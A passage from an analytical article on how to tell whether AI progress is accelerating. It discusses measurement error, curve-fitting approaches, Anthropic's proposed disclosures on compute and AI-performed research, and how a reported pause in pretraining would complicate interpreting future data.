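If each score had an error of two points, the gain between two models would have an error of nearly three. In February, a pace that had doubled and then held steady would look the same as a hyperbola. By May the two would differ by about nine points, which is enough to tell them apart, but on the hyperbola the pace would already be almost five times the old one.

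More scores would be most useful if Anthropic dated every model by when its own staff could first use it and published each model's training compute. Analysts could then fit the kinds of curve that Epoch AI compared on public data. One kind has separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and allows both a jump and a change of slope. Fitting it to Anthropic's scores would directly test nostalgebraist's reading. Another allows the pace to keep rising, but only logarithmically, which would be a real acceleration without a blow-up.

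Identifying the causes of the acceleration requires different data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The compute figures would help separate AI's contribution from that of other inputs, especially if the company also reported how many researchers it had hired. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could see the evidence that METR had to leave out, though the public would still depend on their judgment.

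The next year of data may be harder to interpret than the last. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the index rises more slowly in early 2027, the cause could be that delay, the end of a one-off gain, or a feedback loop that was never compounding. Anyone tracking the pace will need to know when the company chose to slow down and by how much.
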